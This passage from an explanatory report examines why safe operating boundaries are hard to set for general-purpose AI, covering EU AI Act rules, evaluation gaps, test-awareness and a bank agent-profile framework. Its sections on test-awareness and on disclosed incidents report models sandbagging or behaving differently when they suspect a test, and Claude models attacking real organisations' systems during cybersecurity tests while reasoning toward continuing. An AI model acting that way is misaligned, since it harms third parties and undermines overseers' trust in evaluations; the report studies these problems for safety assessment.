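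The Act again classifies systems built on these models by their intended purpose. In its draft guidelines, the Commission proposes to treat a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's marketing promoted them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reasons that users, not providers, define the intended purpose of a general-purpose system because they decide what to do with it. The draft gives providers less room to rely on that reasoning, but it is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

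Consistent paperwork would make a list of intended uses more accurate, but users could still ignore it. The Commission notes that "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition outside a system's intended purpose, so a provider may know that people will use its system in a certain way and still leave that use off the list. The Act sensibly treats such misuse separately, but this confirms that intended purpose alone does not describe where a system will operate.

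As of early December 2026, the EU's rules based on capability are enforceable, but most of those that depend on intended purpose are about a year or more away. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for AI in already regulated products will follow in August 2028. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models,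 block market access* (2026).

### When a customer changes the model or its use

Hacker and Holweg find six ways in which a company that buys access to a model can become legally responsible for the model or for what it does. A company that builds a model into its own product becomes the provider of that product, though not of the model. A company takes on the heavier duties of a high-risk provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. The last two ways are modifying the model itself and marketing it under the company's own brand, which Hacker and Holweg think should count by analogy with the rule for systems.

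A model's purpose can change without any technical work. Hacker and Holweg write that if a human resources (HR) department runs a few job candidates through ChatGPT for an initial screening, the employer immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the result by hand. The rule puts responsibility on the organisation that knows about the use. But an HR department that did not realise this is unlikely to have written down the conditions in which the screening works, and OpenAI may not know about the screening.

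The rules on modification are less clear. Customers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that they become providers of the modified model only if this takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes a broader test, under which customers become providers if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third figure is an indication of such a change. Under either test, most fine-tuning does not give the customer a model provider's duties.

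The threshold has two weaknesses. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not specify whether to add successive modifications together. A customer could fine-tune a model four times, each time using 10 percent of the original computing power, and reach 40 percent without any single round exceeding the threshold. Computing power is also a poor measure of danger. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech, which could make the model much riskier with little computing power. They propose combining the compute threshold with an assessment of the modification's consequences.

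Even harmless fine-tuning can make a list of intended uses inaccurate, because the customer is then running a different model from the one the original developer tested. If the customer stays below the threshold, it may have no duty as a model provider to say which of the original claims still hold.

### Whether to regulate models at all

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that generality makes general-purpose models poor targets for regulation. Tools that screen tenants, borrowers or job applicants do different work but raise similar concerns about fairness and accountability, so one set of rules can cover them. The uses of a model that writes both children's stories and legal documents share no such concern. They have mostly technical features in common, such as the model's size and the computing power used to build it. Wang and colleagues argue that rules based on those features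 apply widely but have little substance.

Companies can also get around technical definitions. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned instead to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, a method that may be no safer. An AI company could similarly look for ways to get the same capabilities with less computing power. Wang and colleagues therefore want regulators to focus on uses and consequences. They would accept technical thresholds only where rules about uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms.

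Hacker and Holweg argue the opposite, because one developer can often fix a fault in a model more cheaply than a thousand customers can, and the developer knows the model better. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also think that the AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones, which they compare to giving a family doctor more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on an eye.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues do not want to exempt developers from responsibility, and their exception for severe risks would allow rules on, for example, biological weapons. Hacker and Holweg want developers to test the base model and customers to test their own versions in context. Neither paper explains how to write a single list of safe uses for the model itself.

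Most governments have not tried to write such a list either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. It compared each definition with six features of general-purpose AI, including large scale and the ability to perform a variety of tasks.

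| What Schwab and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with a definition of general-purpose AI or a type of it | 17 of 20 |
| Legal and policy documents that include such a definition | 42 of 101 |
| Binding laws and rules that include one | 5 of 20 |
| Definitions that leave out the variety of tasks | Just over two thirds of 52 |
| Definitions with none of the six features | 18 of 52 |
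| Jurisdictions that add a capability threshold and official designation | 2 (the EU and South Korea) |

The 18 definitions with none of the features describe generative AI by its output, such as text or images. Output is easy to check, but it distinguishes kinds of product, not safe uses from unsafe ones. Definitions are also rarest in binding instruments, where they would matter most. Of the 20 in the sample, 15 impose duties without defining the class of AI in question. The sample leaves out the United States and China, and the researchers drew their six features partly from the AI Act, which partly explains the EU's top score. The counts are still good evidence that lawmakers have not agreed on what makes a model general-purpose.

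### Drawing the boundary by exclusion

If nobody can list all the acceptable uses, a developer or government could list the unacceptable ones instead. This sets the boundary by exclusion, whereas an ODD sets it mainly by inclusion. A list of unacceptable uses can be much shorter, and people who disagree about what a model is good for may still agree that it should not help make nerve gas.

Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 concern uses, 24 concern capabilities and 13 concern harmful outcomes. But developers cannot see prohibited uses any more easily than permitted ones, and 56 percent of the prohibitions do not mention any way to detect a breach. The lists also grow, so a system can become prohibited without changing. For example, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, new EU bans took effect on 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse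 material or intimate images of people without their consent.

Dangerous-capability thresholds avoid part of this problem. They specify a level of ability, such as being able to help substantially with building a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. A developer can test for the ability before release, without knowing who will use the model or why. For severe harms that do not depend much on the application, thresholds are better than a list of uses. But governments have made little use of them. Schwab and colleagues found no prohibition that set a capability threshold. They found one prohibition that addressed chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none that addressed offensive hacking.

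Forbidding certain uses also leaves most uses unaddressed. Let F be the set of forbidden uses and O, as before, the set of conditions the safety claim covers. A use outside F is not necessarily inside O. The hospital's translations are legal, and a model that produces them may be well below every dangerous-capability threshold, but the hospital cannot tell from either fact how often the model gets a dose wrong.

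A list of exclusions can define a working boundary if someone vouches for everything that remains. Waymo's weather limit worked this way, because the company was prepared to defend its cars' driving in all weather except widespread snow or ice. The developer of a general-purpose model would similarly have to claim that the model is acceptably safe for every use not forbidden. Few developers would want to defend that claim, which would require evidence about uses that nobody has thought of yet.

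### Classes of use and single applications

Sorting uses into broad classes is a compromise. The AI Act does this with its list of high-risk use cases, which the Commission must review every year and can amend. Such a list is finite, and an employer can usually tell whether it is recruiting. But a class determines how much scrutiny a system needs without showing whether the system works. "Recruitment" could cover both drafting a job advertisement and rejecting an applicant, and a model might do the first well and the second badly. Classes are still a reasonable way to decide where assessors should look first.

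Khlaaf proposes assessing each application, which deals more directly with the problem of visibility. The hospital knows what it is translating, for whom, and whether a nurse will check the text. It can choose a level of detail that suits its own risks, even if that level would not suit other customers. But this approach means accepting that the model itself has no boundary of the kind an ODD provides, and it shifts much of the work to organisations that may know little about AI.

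It also works poorly for general assistants that companies sell directly to the public, because nobody has chosen an application before the user starts typing. A developer could reply that people accept other general tools without a list of safe uses. Wang and colleagues note that the law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone. The comparison is fair for deliberate misuse but weaker for ordinary errors, because a telephone transmits a recipe and a prescription equally well, whereas a language model may be reliable on one and not the other. A user who asks about a prescription often cannot tell whether the model is reliable on it, which leaves the developer as the only organisation able to set a limit.

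## Why testing does not show where safe operation ends

Even a developer that knew every use of its model would have to test the model in each one, and good test results often fail to predict good results in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the "evaluation gap" and gives several reasons for it. Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure, because a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. Benchmark scores also miss some harms. In one study the report cites, language models fine-tuned to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot anticipate every way a model might fail.

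According to Relins and Birks (2026) in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a more basic difficulty is that most tasks like summarising a witness statement for the police have no agreed standard of success. Nobody can therefore calculate a general-purpose model's error rate on them, as they could for a system that only matches faces. A summary can get every fact it includes right and still mislead by leaving one out.

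Relins and Birks support this with a study of computer code, where automatic tests should make checking easy. In *Research Update* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, attempt 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The model passed the projects' own tests 38 percent of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 solutions by hand and found that none was usable without changes.

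Relins and Birks conclude that code which passed the tests was "frequently" unfit for use. This study gives limited support for that conclusion because only four of the 15 solutions had passed. METR estimated that those four needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on a typical task. Most of the faults were in testing, documentation and formatting, although one of the four also got the core function wrong. Falling short of the standards of two large, strict projects does not make the code dangerous.

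### Similar tasks, different results

The limits of a general-purpose model are hard to find by testing, because its performance can drop sharply between tasks that look alike. Researchers call such performance "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes it as pockets of competence and holes of error whose locations users do not know at first. The limit of a physical component is often easier to find, because engineers can test along a scale. If a pump works at 60 and 80 degrees, it will probably work at 70, and engineers can raise the temperature until it fails.

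*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks. Each model attempted every task eight times and could use a set of provided cases to develop its work. The researchers scored the finished work on both the provided cases and hidden ones. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, scores (out of 100) were 18 points lower on the hidden cases. One task was to rebuild three-dimensional parts from drawings. In its best attempt, Google's Gemini 4 Argon rebuilt a provided flange and a provided bracket exactly, scoring 1.00 for each, but it scored 0.14 on a hidden flange and 0.00 on a hidden bracket.

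Some of this gap arises because models fit their work to the cases they can see, and because the researchers chose tasks that leading models found hard. But an assessor with only the visible cases would still have overrated the work. On two tasks, the researchers gave models another hour and told some of them to check every change against the visible cases. Those models did no better on the hidden cases than models given only the extra hour.

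How difficult a task seems to people is also a poor guide to how well a model will do it. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, leading models scored 78 to 80 percent on questions about the work of healthcare practitioners but only 36 to 43 percent on questions about office and administrative support. These scores suggest that a model good enough for medicine may not be good enough for office work, though a company could easily assume it would be. The questions may differ in difficulty, and the results for occupations that the test covers only lightly are provisional.

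Results for one model may not apply to another. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 visual problems on which people averaged 96.1 percent. The best model solved 10.6 percent, and there was little overlap between the problems that different models solved.

A low average error can hide bad failures, as with Waymo's freeway record. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studied small networks trained on an artificial task with fully known rules. The networks' average error was less than one-thirtieth of the study's threshold for success. But on specially constructed inputs, the probabilities they gave were wrong by up to about 26 percentage points.

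Random testing can easily miss such failures. Suppose a model always fails in one region of its uses, and that region makes up a share s of the total. The chance that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − s)^n.

If the unsafe region makes up one in 1,000 uses, then 1,000 tests have a 37 percent chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 tests. A single failure would show that the region exists, but not how far it extends. These figures also hold only if testers can sample uses at random, which the developer of a general-purpose model usually cannot do.

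A single success is also weak evidence. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of elementary tasks that leading models still sometimes fail, asks whether such models lack an ability or have it but use it inconsistently. If a model is inconsistent, testers have to repeat each task many times before placing that task inside the boundary.

### From benchmark to working use

An automatic grader checks only part of what people need from the work, so testers could choose the right tasks and still measure the wrong thing. METR (2026) examined this in a larger study of code, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. Four people who maintain three of the projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models and 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each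 solution.

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of those human solutions, so METR adjusted the models' results for the reviewers' strictness. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. The models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests. The maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style, but others because the code failed to solve the problem or broke something else.

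METR does not attribute the whole gap to a lack of ability. The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better prompting might have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of 24 points is probably out of date. But the problem persists. Cole and colleagues found that every model they tested, including the strongest, Claude Fable 5.2, scored lower on hidden cases.

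Assessors cannot correct for the gap by subtracting a fixed amount from each benchmark score, because the gap varies. Among 11 of the models that Cole and colleagues compared, it ranged from 10 to 35 points. It also varied by task, from almost nothing to about 70 points. In METR's study, GPT-5 wrote code of substantially lower quality than Anthropic's models did, a difference that the automatic tests could not detect.

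The same problem could affect the hospital that translates discharge instructions. An automatic grader that counts matching words would barely penalise a translation that changed "one tablet" to "four tablets", so the model could score 98 percent even if its translation led a patient to take a poisonous dose.

### What a model can do depends on its set-up

A test measures a model in one configuration, with particular instructions, tools and computing power. Changing any of these can change what the model is able to do.

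Changing a single number in the instructions can change a model's score. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours for a task, and kept the task and tools the same. When told eight, it scored 14.3 points higher on designing an aircraft and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. Yet most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours, and no run in either group reached its limit. Opus had apparently paced its work to fit the stated deadline. GLM-5.3 scored the same on the aircraft task with a stated limit of eight hours as with sixteen.

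More working time can also change which model is best. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 5 to 7 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 when both had an eighth of the full time or less, but 10 points lower when both had the full time. A buyer who compared the two in short tests would have picked the model that does worse on long projects.

Tools are harder to generalise about. Web search made no measurable difference in the same study. By contrast, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that performance improved significantly after the research group upgraded the software around the models, their test environments and their token limits in February 2026. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's scores on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, by changing two settings in the developer interface. In tests reported in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), the same supporting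 software raised one model's score to the top of a scale and left another's unchanged. The paper reasonably recommends that evaluators report the configuration behind each result.

This dependence affects tests of dangerous capabilities and tests of reliability in opposite ways. Let A(c) be a model's ability in configuration c. Testers can try only some configurations, so the best result they see is a lower bound:

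highest A(c) among tested configurations ≤ highest A(c) among all configurations.

A model that fails to help with a weapon in testing might succeed with better tools or more time, so the test cannot prove that the model is below a danger threshold. Tests can also overstate reliability, because a customer may use a weaker configuration than the one the developer tested. For example, a hospital that cuts the model's computing power to save money may get a higher error rate than the published one.

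Legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training have a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which these thresholds do not count.

### When a model takes a situation for a test

Some models behave differently when they take a situation for a test. They may behave better than they would in real use, or show less ability than they have ("sandbagging"). Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from deployment more often.

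Suppose q is the probability that a model takes a situation x for a test. Its overall chance of causing harm is then

P(harm | x) = q · P(harm | x, taken for a test) + (1 − q) · P(harm | x, taken for real).

Suppose the model correctly classifies 90 percent of tests as tests but also misclassifies 2 percent of real situations as tests. If it causes harm in 1 percent of the situations it classifies as tests and 30 percent of those it classifies as real, assessors will measure a harm rate of 3.9 percent, while the true rate in use is 29.4 percent. If the 1 and 30 percent rates are swapped, assessors will measure 27.1 percent, while the true rate is about 1.6 percent. Test results can therefore greatly understate or overstate how often the model causes harm in use.

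Developers can estimate q only indirectly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports how often the language model Beam said it might be in a test, both in safety evaluations and in real use. The rates were similar, except in evaluations of attempts to bypass its safeguards. This is mildly reassuring, but the report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### The Anthropic incidents

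In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three of them on 30 July. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth, from January.

Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target in an environment built by an outside partner. The written limit was a prompt, which told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access but did not specify which systems it could attack. The technical limit was meant to be a sealed network, but a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed left it open to the internet.

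The models' beliefs about their surroundings differed too. "Belief" here means what a model stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | How it described the real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Continued until it used up its token budget, though it tried eight times to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Continued until it lost access |
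| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Continued despite strong evidence that they were real |
| Internal research model | A replica of the internet, and later real | Stopped after concluding that they were real |

Anthropic at first largely accepted these statements and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

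Anthropic re-ran Opus 4.7 from points in the incident with altered evidence to find out what would have stopped it. Without changes, the model acted against the real company's system in about 69 percent of re-runs. Adding a record that showed the company to be a long-established business barely changed the rate, to 67 percent. A notice on the system forbidding access cut it to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. For this model, a written limit worked once it covered the right condition. Clearer signs that it was not in a simulation made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

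The conditions the models actually met, which ASAM calls the operational domain, differed from those the testers had described. The testers did not know they were outside their own boundary. Any safety claim about a sealed simulation would not have covered these runs, but nobody could have known this from the prompt.

Anthropic says that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Isolation would not have prevented this one, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test.

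Anthropic's earlier tests had not revealed the problem. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and that could not be solved within its scope. The tests lacked this combination of conditions, much as Waymo's ODD lacked closed lanes. Anthropic has since added such exercises. In a simulated version scored over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent.

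In every run with severe harm, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. The percentages are hard to interpret because the situation was indeed fake, and a model that acts harmfully only in simulations might be safe in real use. However, Mythos 5 had already mistaken the real internet for a simulation. The rates are probably also higher than a fixed test would produce, since the automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this scenario, but the results do not measure how often they would cause harm in ordinary use.

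### When limited testing is enough

A safety engineer could reply that nobody needs to find the whole boundary, because engineers can keep a system within a small, well-tested region or limit the damage it can do. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) extends the logic of an operational design domain (ODD) from driverless cars to every deployed AI system, so that a claim about performance applies only to the users, environments and conditions included in the measurement.

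Test results can predict performance in use when the tests resemble that use. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) treats the difference between benchmark and deployment performance as roughly the sum of the contributions from each assumption that fails, so the difference is close to zero when every assumption holds. The experiments by Cole and colleagues offer some support. In nine tasks, the researchers drew the provided and hidden cases in the same way, and in five of these the gap was at most 3.1 points.

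Suppose the hospital translates 3,000 randomly chosen discharge letters and a bilingual clinician finds no dangerous error. By the same arithmetic as before, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one letter in 1,000 would contain one. The hospital can get this useful evidence without testing the model's unrelated abilities. But the evidence applies only to similar letters and the configuration tested. The overall result may also hide a higher error rate for some kinds of letter. If one letter in 100 concerns a child, the sample contains only about 30 such letters, and finding no dangerous error in 30 letters rules out only error rates above about 10 percent. The hospital would have to test more letters about children or not use the model for them.

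A system can still fail at a narrow task if conditions change. One *OWE-Bench* task was to detect faults in machine bearings. Every attempt scored perfectly on the machines provided, but scores on new machines were at least 67 points lower. The hospital therefore also needs a way to notice unfamiliar letters while the system runs.

Capping the consequences of errors requires less knowledge of the model. If a shop's chatbot can refund at most £20 per customer and £500 per day, the shop cannot lose more than £500 a day in refunds, even if every refund is a mistake. Without the daily limit, 10,000 mistaken refunds of £20 would cost £200,000. The payment system has to enforce both limits itself, whatever the chatbot infers about its situation. Refund limits also do not stop the chatbot from telling a customer to mix two cleaning products that produce a poisonous gas.

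Anthropic's tests relied on a cap of this kind. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which was acceptable only while the network was sealed. The cap failed because nobody had properly checked it. The earliest known incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Even so, checking whether a machine can reach the internet is far easier than predicting everything a model might do there, so a cap is often the better use of effort when all serious harm must pass through one channel.

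A general assistant sold to the public rarely meets either condition, because its users decide both what to ask and what to do with the answers.

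## Setting the boundary around a deployment instead of a model

An organisation knows more than the developer about how it uses a general-purpose model, so it can try to draw a boundary around its own deployment even if nobody can draw one around the model. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed way of doing this for banks and other financial firms, whose agents fall outside the US regulators' latest guidance on model risk. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, is sponsoring the work. Mike Hsu, the first author, used to head the US agency that supervises national banks.

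The proposal concerns agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools, such as by sending an email or changing a record. An agent with read-only access to a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with access to live accounts. Hsu and colleagues therefore assess each deployment separately and record when its configuration was in force. A vendor's test results can support, but not replace, a claim about the deployment.

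### What the claim covers

The firm records its claim in a document called an Agent Reliability Profile. It claims that the agent works reliably within a stated scope, which has five components on four axes:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

D is the deployment, T is how much the agent does on its own, and O is its operational design domain (ODD). A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the "control envelope", meaning the safeguards around the agent. Automated driving also separates the level of automation from the ODD. Hsu and colleagues add actions and safeguards to cover the agent's affordances, because agents can do many more kinds of things than automated vehicles can.

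**Autonomy.** The scale has five tiers, which differ in what the agent does and in who takes over when it cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Nobody needs to |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task in several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person |
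| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when it meets a stated hazard | The person, after a handoff |
| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, within limits that software enforces | The system, by entering a tested safe state |

If nobody has specified the agent's limits or its fallback, the deployment has the status U, for "unprofiled". The firm must then fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

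The tier depends on what people actually do. If a firm configures an agent so that a person must approve every action, but the logs show that reviewers accept everything without checking, the firm has to classify the agent as T3 instead of T2. The evidence includes how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. The firm can also test reviewers by planting harmless but incorrect proposals, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

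The quality of human review can make a large difference. Suppose an agent makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases. With the same agent and settings, reviewers who catch 90 percent of the mistakes let 20 through, while reviewers who catch 30 percent let 140 through. So a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human supervisor has stopped paying attention.

**Domain.** The ODD records the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. A firm picks its tier, actions and safeguards from fixed lists, but Hsu and colleagues call the ODD an "open set" because they expect new use cases to keep appearing. They have identified 52 candidates so far, from mortgage origination to software development. The form of the entry can be standard, but each firm has to write its own content. A hospital could adopt the same form, but health care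 experts would have to draw up its use cases.

Each use case also varies with the customers, the sensitivity of the data, the cost of failure and the jurisdiction. If each of these four factors had only three possible values, the 52 use cases would become 4,212 domains. That number matters less than the size of Khlaaf's table of hazards, because a firm describes only the deployments it runs. But the granularity problem remains, because "servicing chat" and "collections and hardship" are separate entries on the list, and a customer can move from one to the other by mentioning a missed mortgage payment.

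An agent that leaves its domain should halt, refuse or pass the case to a person. For example, a market research agent should refuse to act on a margin call, a demand that an investor put up more money. The claim about the domain fails if the agent carries on.

**Actions.** The 12 classes of action run roughly from harmless to irreversible. A draft is easy to discard, a message to a customer is hard to take back, and a completed wire transfer is irreversible. Creating other agents or giving them credentials comes last because it increases what the agent can do. On this axis alone, an agent that reads files unsupervised is less risky than one that prepares a wire transfer for one-click approval.

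This is probably the easiest part of the claim to check. Banks already run systems that control who can do what, so an assessor can compare an agent's credentials with A⁺ without judging the quality of any text. The claim fails if the credentials allow an action outside A⁺. Groups of agents are harder to check because one agent may retrieve data, another prepare a payment and a third submit it, even though none could do all three alone. Assessors therefore have to test the whole chain.

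**Safeguards.** A catalogue of 55 controls includes spending caps, restricted credentials, human approval and a tested kill switch. A claim about safeguards fails if a safeguard is documented but missing from the running system. Hsu and colleagues leave the choice of safeguards to firms and their regulators, so an accurate description of weak safeguards would pass this test.

The full profile adds four things to the scope:

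P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}.

E is the evidence, V is how long the claim lasts, and I identifies the deployment, the issuer and the method. F is a set of "floors", which are pass-or-fail conditions. An agent that fails any floor gets no profile, however well it performs overall, so floors address the problem with averages seen in Waymo's freeway record.

### An agent that sorts money-laundering alerts

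One of the paper's two worked examples is an agent that helps a bank investigate possible money laundering. When monitoring software raises an alert about a customer's transactions, the agent examines the case and recommends what to do, and an analyst decides. The table sets out the claim and applies the general tests to it.

| Part of the scope | What the bank claims | A finding that would disprove it |
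|---|---|---|
| T | T2: an analyst approves every decision on a case | Analysts approve recommendations without reading them |
| O | Retail alerts about structuring and rapid movement of funds | The agent carries on with a sanctions case |
| A⁺ | Read, analyse, draft a narrative and recommend | The agent's credentials also let it write to the case file |
| A⁻ | No filing reports, closing cases, freezing accounts, contacting customers or third parties, or sharing customer data outside the case | The bank finds that the agent is able to close a case |
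| C | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data and a record that preserves the evidence | The agent can change customer data |

Structuring means splitting transactions into amounts small enough to avoid a bank's reporting rules. Adding a note to the case file is on neither list of actions, but the bank would still breach its claim by allowing it, because any action outside A⁺ counts as a failure. The claim therefore sets its boundary by listing what is allowed, as a car's ODD mostly does. Testers can still use the list of prohibitions to decide which attempts to provoke.

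The agent must also meet four minimum requirements. It must not attempt a prohibited decision, filing or customer contact, and it must not invent facts in a narrative. Testers must verify how it handles customer data. It must also recognise the limits of its domain at a rate above a mandatory threshold, which the example does not specify.

None of these floors requires the recommendations to be right. An agent that recommended closing every alert could meet all four, provided it recognised cases outside its domain. Its poor accuracy should appear in the test results but would not automatically stop the bank from issuing the profile. A bank that adopted this example would be wise to add a floor for missed crimes.

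The claim excludes trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, complex shell companies, other jurisdictions and any configuration with looser safeguards. Some of these exclusions would be hard to apply. For example, a run of small cash deposits could be ordinary structuring or could finance terrorism, and an investigation may be the only way to find out. The agent might do most of that investigation before there was any sign that the case was outside its domain. The bank could instead define the domain by the monitoring rule that raised the alert. That would be easy to check, but the domain would then include some terrorist-financing cases.

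The claim lasts one month. It ends sooner if the model, the tools, the types of laundering covered or the safeguards change materially.

### How a claim lapses

V combines a validity window, after which a claim lapses unless someone renews it, with an "invalidation list" of triggers. These usually include moving the agent into a new domain, letting it take a more consequential class of action, removing a critical safeguard, and changing the model or its software in a way that could alter the behaviour tested. The list is machine-readable and should also identify changes that need only partial retesting and changes that make no difference.

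Hsu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that handles payment problems for a bank. When the vendor releases a new version of the model, the bank suspends the agent's profile until it has retested the agent, and the bank's governance committee can see the suspension the same day. This adds a rule for what happens after release, which Khlaaf's method lacked.

Applying the rule takes judgement, because nobody can be sure before testing whether an update will change an agent's behaviour. A cautious bank would suspend the profile at every update, while a less cautious one could call most updates immaterial. The paper leaves open which changes need a full new evaluation and which need only limited retesting.

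The list also fails if nobody notices a change. A footnote suggests that the profile instead lapse automatically every N days unless someone re-asserts or revalidates it with fresh information. The month-long window in the worked examples already has much the same effect. Automatic expiry is safer against unnoticed changes, but much depends on how the firm renews the claim. An owner who re-asserts it after checking only the settings could miss a change in the model's behaviour that a new test would reveal.

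Neither method removes the risk between assessments, because a profile describes an agent at one moment and agents change continuously. The paper lists this among its limitations.

### Three levels of assurance

A profile has the same structure whether or not anyone has tested the agent, so it also has to show how good the evidence is. Hsu and colleagues define three levels:

- **Level 1, asserted.** The firm compiles the profile from its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent.
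- **Level 2, validated.** The firm tests the agent in its own environment.
- **Level 3, verified.** A qualified independent assessor runs those tests.

Level 1 can still reveal problems, such as a policy that specifies read-only access for an agent whose credentials also allow it to write. Firms could use this level to inventory all their agents with little effort and reserve the more demanding levels for the riskier ones.

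The levels can differ between the four axes, and the lowest one becomes the headline:

L_headline = min{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C}.

Suppose an independent assessor has verified the alert agent's domain, actions and safeguards, but the bank has only asserted its autonomy tier. The headline is then Level 1. An average would give 2.5 and hide that nobody had checked whether the analysts read what they approve. Autonomy may often be the weakest axis, because even an independent assessor needs the bank's own approval logs to judge it.

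The headline level measures evidence rather than safety, so a Level 3 agent that moves money unsupervised could be more dangerous than a Level 1 agent that only reads public documents.

A separate flag shows that an independent assessor has run the agent in a shared test environment with hidden scenarios. This makes results comparable between firms, but it does not raise the level, because the shared environment differs from the one where the agent works. Building such an environment is the last of five planned stages and probably the most expensive.

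### Platforms where staff build agents continuously

This assumes that a firm can say what its deployment is. Many large financial firms now run internal platforms on which employees create and modify their own agents. BNY, a US bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform, and Stripe, a payments company, connects its agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. Hsu and colleagues call the domain of such a platform "open by construction". The tools can differ from one session to the next, and the set of agents also changes.

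A single profile for the whole platform would be too broad to exclude anything, and separate profiles made by hand would be impractical. If each of BNY's 20,000 builders made just one agent with a profile that expired after a month, the bank would have to make 240,000 renewals a year. Separate profiles would also miss shared faults, such as a template that gives every agent too much access.

The paper's answer is to give the platform its own profile, which sets a ceiling on what any agent built there may do. In symbols, the platform's owner claims that for every session s

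T(s) ≤ T_max, A(s) ⊆ A_max and R(s) ⊆ R_authorised(s),

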